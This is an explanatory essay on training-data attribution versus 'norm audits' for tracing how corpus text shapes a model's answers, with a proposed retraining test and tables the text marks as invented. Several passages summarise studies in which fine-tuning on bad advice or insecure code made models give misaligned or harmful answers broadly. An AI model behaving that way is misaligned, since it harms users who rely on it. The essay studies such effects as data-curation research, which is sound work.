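Even with a contrast, a score based on particular sentences can favour documents that happen to share their wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite a study in which a simple word-matching search did as well as influence methods, or better, at finding the sources of facts. They propose replacing the test sentence's log probability with a measure of a concept inside the model. When the model reads a text x, its activity at a given layer is a vector a(x). Researchers can find a direction v in this space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and use

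f(x) = v · a(x)

as the behaviour in the influence function.

To test this, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets that mixed ordinary examples with harmful or faulty ones, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Training on such examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another model rate how evil its answers were. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

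It took about as long as the ordinary method, at almost 20 minutes per 1,000 examples. A shortcut that only calculates v · a(x) for each training example took 57 seconds and was often about as effective as ordinary influence functions. The shortcut measures how strongly the model associates an example with the concept, rather than estimating what training on that example would do. This is closer to labelling a document's content, as a norm audit does, though the shortcut may ignore the writer's stance.

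These experiments covered fine-tuning data only. Nobody has shown that concept-based scores would do as well on a pretraining corpus, where relevant passages are much rarer.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The standard influence function uses only the finished model, so it ignores the order in which the model saw the documents. Methods that follow a document's effect through the training run also have errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by leaving examples out of single training steps and completing the training again.

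The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Existing methods assume that the weights move in proportion to the current gradient. Most models are trained with AdamW, which also takes account of earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Using the right rule raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation at the highest rate rose only from 0.16 to 0.28.

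Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step's effect as linear. The error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. At the lowest learning rate tested, the correlation for Llama reached 0.67. Pretraining usually has higher learning rates and far more steps than these short training runs, so estimates are likely to be least reliable for documents that a model saw early in pretraining.

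The effects of removing documents one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together, as in the example with documents A and B. This matters for widely held norms because, if thousands of sermons have the same message, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if removing them all would change the model's answers. Averaging scores over a bin can also hide influence, since the scores of sermons that push a model towards obedience could cancel out those of essays on the same topic that push it the other way.

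### What a positive score says about a document

A positive score is an estimate that training slightly more on the document would strengthen the chosen behaviour. The document's writer may not approve of the behaviour or even mention it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* points out that the examples with the most influence on a factual answer often don't state the fact. They may instead teach the model which kinds of names usually follow a certain phrase.

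The documents in the following table are invented, but each could plausibly get a positive score for the completion "A grown son should obey his father".

| Document | Writer's stance on the norm | Possible reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| A sermon telling grown sons to obey | Supports | It states the norm |
| A history that quotes the sermon to criticise it | Opposes | It repeats the sermon's wording |
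| A novel in which grown sons ask their fathers' permission | Unclear | The model generalises from the scenes |
| A page of questions and answers about inheritance | None | It contains similar words or has a similar format |

Negative scores need the same caution. Matlin and colleagues explain that a "suppressive" bin has gradients that oppose those of the test questions, which doesn't make its text harmful. The sign also depends on the question; the book-club pages scored +16.0 for one test and −7.3 for another. Without stance labels, an auditor who deleted every high-scoring document could remove both the sermon and the history that criticises it.

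## Comparing a norm audit with attribution as a predictor

A developer considering dropping part of a corpus, or including it twice, may want to know how the model's answers about obeying one's parents would change. The developer can predict the change with either a norm audit or attribution, then retrain the model to see which prediction was closer.

Neither method was designed specifically to forecast the effect of removing or doubling documents. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing it are separate changes, and that an estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others. An influence score estimates the effect of a slight change in weight, so using it to forecast a removal or a doubling goes beyond what it estimates. An audit doesn't estimate effects, so it yields a forecast only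 with an added assumption, such as that the model's answers move towards whichever view gains in share.

### Scoring forecasts by retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. It has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test question.
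3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents in it. The total is the forecast.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the forecasts and the recorded outputs.

The forecast for a subset S is g(S) = Σ τ_i, the sum of the scores τ_i of the documents in S. The researcher repeats the calculation for every test question and averages the results. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable average. They prefer this method to judging by eye whether the top-ranked documents look relevant, which is subjective.

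The same procedure works for an audit. Give each document 1 if it supports the norm, −1 if it opposes it and 0 otherwise, and add these up instead. Rank correlation compares only orderings, so it doesn't matter that the audit counts documents while the model's output is a percentage. Here are invented figures for four subsets:

| Subset | Obedient answers after retraining | Sum of attribution scores | Supporting minus opposing documents |
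|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 9 | 400 |
| B | 58% | 4 | 450 |
| C | 55% | 6 | 100 |
| D | 51% | 1 | 150 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and n is the number of subsets. Attribution puts B and C in the wrong order, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The audit puts two pairs in the wrong order, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 0.6.

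Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a fair test also needs a measure of error. Adding up attribution scores can also make forecasts less accurate, because parts of a corpus may reinforce or duplicate one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adapts the score to groups of training data. In one experiment, a method's direct forecasts for combinations of groups had a correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes, compared with 0.386 for sums of its scores for the individual groups. An auditor should also be allowed to forecast from the balance of support and opposition in the whole subset.

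Chance in training also lowers the score, however good the forecasts are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a formula that goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance caused by training randomness divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. The estimated λ was 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. With λ at 3.43, a method whose true correlation is 0.8 would score 0.38 with one model per subset and 0.62 with five. Researchers can estimate λ and correct for it by training only two models per subset. In tests, this matched the accuracy of the usual five-model score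 with two to five times fewer retrainings.

An audit and an attribution method tested on the same retrained models have the same λ, so the noise doesn't favour either. But it shrinks the measured gap between them, which makes a real difference easier to miss.

### A test for obedience to parents

The following design uses the scale of a protocol that Matlin and colleagues sketch for a related question. Researchers would sort 10 billion tokens of Dolma 3 by topic and format, then merge or split the bins into 60 groups of equal size. They would then draw 100 random subsets of 30 groups and train two 410-million-parameter models on each subset.

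The subsets have to be built from whole groups of documents, because random subsets of single documents would hardly differ. If 10,000 documents support obedience, a random half of the corpus will nearly always contain between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. Subsets built from whole groups vary much more, at least if support for obedience is concentrated in some kinds of text.

Removing or adding random subsets is also unlike any change a developer would make on purpose. *MAGIC* achieves nearly perfect scores in small settings, such as fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model, but those scores are for random removals. The test therefore needs a second part, in which each method picks the 1% of documents it ranks as most favourable to obedience. The researcher trains five models without those documents and five with an extra copy of them.

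The outcome measure is how often the model assigns the obedient ending a higher probability in 400 unfinished sentences about parents and children, each with an obedient and a disobedient ending. Attribution may use 100 of these sentences. Half of the 300 held-out sentences are in the same style as those 100, and the rest are in new styles, such as dialogue or a letter to an advice column. The auditor writes the codebook without seeing any of the sentences. Everyone files their forecasts before the retraining starts.

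It is hard to give the audit and attribution equal budgets. Scoring this corpus by attribution takes about as much computation as training on it once, which is roughly 17 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. An audit with 3,000 human labels takes 50 hours of human time at a minute per label, so at this scale the audit may well cost more. The cost of attribution grows with the size of the model, but the cost of an audit does not. If one method costs less, the rest of its budget should go to more labels for the audit, or to averaging scores from several models for attribution. The retraining itself would take about 2,700 processor-hours.

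A small pilot would be a sensible first step. If two models trained on the same subset differ as much as models trained on different subsets, the models are too small or the questions too noisy for the test to work.

These results are invented. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in obedient answers to the new styles of question. In this example, differences of less than one point could easily be chance.

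| How the documents were scored | Correlation, same style | Correlation, new styles | Chosen 1% removed | Chosen 1% doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| By counting "obey" and "obedience" | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Norm audit | 0.45 | 0.44 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Attribution | 0.65 | 0.40 | −4.5 | +0.9 |
| Audit and attribution combined | 0.70 | 0.52 | −5.0 | +2.5 |

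The random row shows the score of a method with no predictive value. With 100 subsets, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so the word count in the second row is barely better than chance. Removing the documents that the word count picks changes almost nothing, because "obey" is as common in attacks on obedience as in sermons.

The audit does equally well on both styles of question, as expected, because it never used any questions. With a correlation of 0.44, its typical error is only 10% smaller than the error from forecasting the average for every subset, since √(1 − 0.44²) is about 0.90.

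Attribution clearly predicts better than the norm audit on questions like the ones it used, but not on the others, so part of what it found was text with similar wording. Removing the documents it picks still has a larger effect than removing the audit's picks. Both results are plausible because a method can identify the extremes well and rank everything in between badly. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that treating the model as linear adds substantial error to scores of this kind, but that the scores still separate highly influential documents from uninfluential ones. Doubling the documents attribution picks has no clear effect, perhaps because the model had already learned what it could from them.

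The correlations in the last row are based on an assumed correlation of only 0.3 between the two methods' forecasts. Results like these would be a good reason to use both methods.

### The nearest published comparisons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly compared a norm audit with attribution on any norm. Three studies come close, but each lacks something important.

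The study closest in method is about grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical rules, such as which noun "themselves" can refer to. For each rule, they used hand-written filters to find sentences containing the construction, much as an auditor uses a codebook to find statements of a norm. They set those sentences aside, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. Accuracy on held-out questions fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar random sentences. It also fell further than when they removed sentences that shared words with the test questions.

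For the five rules with enough matching sentences, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that matched the filters. This did less damage than removing influential sentences that lacked the construction. Sentences that matched a filter made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any rule, and under 19% for 14 of the 15 rules. If norms work like grammar, most of the text that leads a model to favour obedience would not mention obedience, and an audit would miss that text.

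Norms may not work like this, because nearly every sentence contains some evidence about grammar, but few mention parents. Dai and colleagues also removed only a sample of the matching sentences, so the rest could have made up for the loss. Some of the largest falls were for rules the models had barely learned in the first place. The study also needed 270 models and 5,700 processor-hours, even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

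In the study closest in subject to a norm audit, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad career advice, which made them give harmful answers on other subjects too. They compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how unsafe a text is. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after training on all the examples. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

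This was a hard test for WildGuard, because every example was harmful and it wasn't designed to grade degrees of harm. In a mixture of good and bad advice, it ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did. A codebook written for the behaviour in question might do better than a general safety classifier, but the experiment shows that a method that labels documents more accurately is not necessarily better at choosing which ones to remove.

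Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They hid fewer than 100 toxic examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scored how well each method found them, with 1 being perfect. WildGuard scored 0.83, and the best gradient-based method scored 0.70 with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. When they added examples in which a model politely refuses a toxic request, WildGuard's score hardly changed, at 0.82, but the gradient method's fell to 0.52 because it mistook the refusals for the toxic examples they resembled. However, when they removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, attribution improved its safety more than strong baselines did.

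Attribution had no such advantage in choosing pretraining text for general ability. Selecting text with a classifier for educational value gave an average accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.3% for gradient similarity and 49.8% for random text. The classifier added 7% to training compute, while gradient similarity multiplied it by 11.

### Attribution methods disagree with each other

The result of comparing a norm audit with attribution could depend on which attribution method the researcher uses. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods belong to four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models, or shared words.

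Methods in the same family agreed moderately on how to rank 1,000 documents. Methods from different families agreed little, and the rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, predicting from one method's scores which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families, and the only cross-family pairs to pass 65% were those between a method based on shared words and one based on embeddings.

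These were fine-tuned models, and the study doesn't show which family is right, but it does mean that evidence from one family can't replace evidence from another. *One Model, Many Morals*, for example, traced a model's moral answers to documents with matching phrases, and a gradient method might have identified quite different ones. The paper also warns that documents from later training stages could turn up often because their worked explanations sound like the model's answers, whether or not the model acquired its moral knowledge there. Schoenegger and Roth add that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report whichever gives the desired answer. Anyone running the test on obedience should therefore name the attribution method in advance.

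### Five kinds of claim

Much of the disagreement about attribution comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five claims, which the table restates with obedience as the example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These sermons contributed to the model's preference for obedience. | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether sermons would have the same effect in a later training run |
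| They contributed because they state the norm as a command. | A reading of the documents that also considers rival explanations, such as shared words or format | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Text with more such commands goes with more obedient answers. | Forecasts checked against results that played no part in making them | Whether changing the text would change the answers |
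| Removing such commands makes the model less obedient. | Training runs that differ only in the removal, with checks for side effects | Whether the explanation is right, and whether the result holds for other models |
| The commands shape a particular mechanism inside the model. | A separately tested account that links the data, the model's internal activity and its answers | Which data to choose next time |

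These claims can be tested separately, so a developer can show that a removal works without knowing why. An audit provides no evidence for the first claim. It is most useful for the second, because its labels describe what the influential documents have in common. The average correlation of 0.88 between corpora and models on policy issues comes closest to supporting the third, but it doesn't establish the fourth.

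Attribution scores alone don't establish the fourth claim either. Matlin and colleagues accept that their own position requires attribution to produce general rules for choosing data. They say the position fails if those rules can't beat cheaper classifiers on a new corpus when both sides have the same total budget, including the cost of discovering the rules.

### When to use which

An audit needs no model, so a developer can run it before training. A critic can also read fifty of the documents labelled as supporting obedience and dispute the labels, which they can't do with the gradients used in attribution. One audit serves every model trained on the corpus, but this is also a weakness, because it gives the same forecast for all of them, and Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differed between models.

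The main objection to audits is that reading a text may not reveal its effect on a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers tried to predict what a fine-tuning dataset would do to a model. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, but a frontier model was right in 86%.

Attribution can find influential text that no codebook describes, but its results depend heavily on the target examples. Jiao and colleagues usually traced toxicity from labelled examples. When they used a model's own unsafe answers instead, the best gradient method's score on one dataset fell from 0.72 to 0.006. The results also depend on the approximations used, since compressing gradients too far can hide the influential documents altogether, according to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*.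 At the scale of a real corpus, attribution scores take a lot of compute to calculate and are hard to confirm, as the capability provenance study showed.

An audit is the natural choice for a corpus that nobody has trained on yet, perhaps along with attribution on a small trial model. If a finished model gives a strange answer and its training data is open, attribution is the better place to start. Matlin and colleagues suggest that attribution is worth the effort when opposite effects cancel out within a broad category, or when rival explanations would lead to different decisions.

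The two methods are probably most useful in sequence. Suppose an audit finds that most support for obeying parents comes from advice columns about ageing relatives, and that much of it is phrased as commands. Matched-passage experiments by Brazilek and Dunn suggest that commands may affect a model more than description does. The researcher could then hypothesize that these columns affect the model's support for obeying parents, and test this with little compute by running attribution on a small model and comparing their scores with those of columns on the same subject that give no such advice. If the columns with the advice score higher, the researcher can retrain the model once without them and once without an equal amount of the other columns.

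Attribution may also rank highly some pages the audit labelled irrelevant, such as questions and answers about inheritance. The auditor should then read these pages, write a new codebook entry for what they seem to share, and test it on a different corpus. If removing the inheritance pages changes the model's answers and removing the advice columns doesn't, the audit's description of the columns' content is still accurate, but the developer should stop using the audit to decide which columns to delete.
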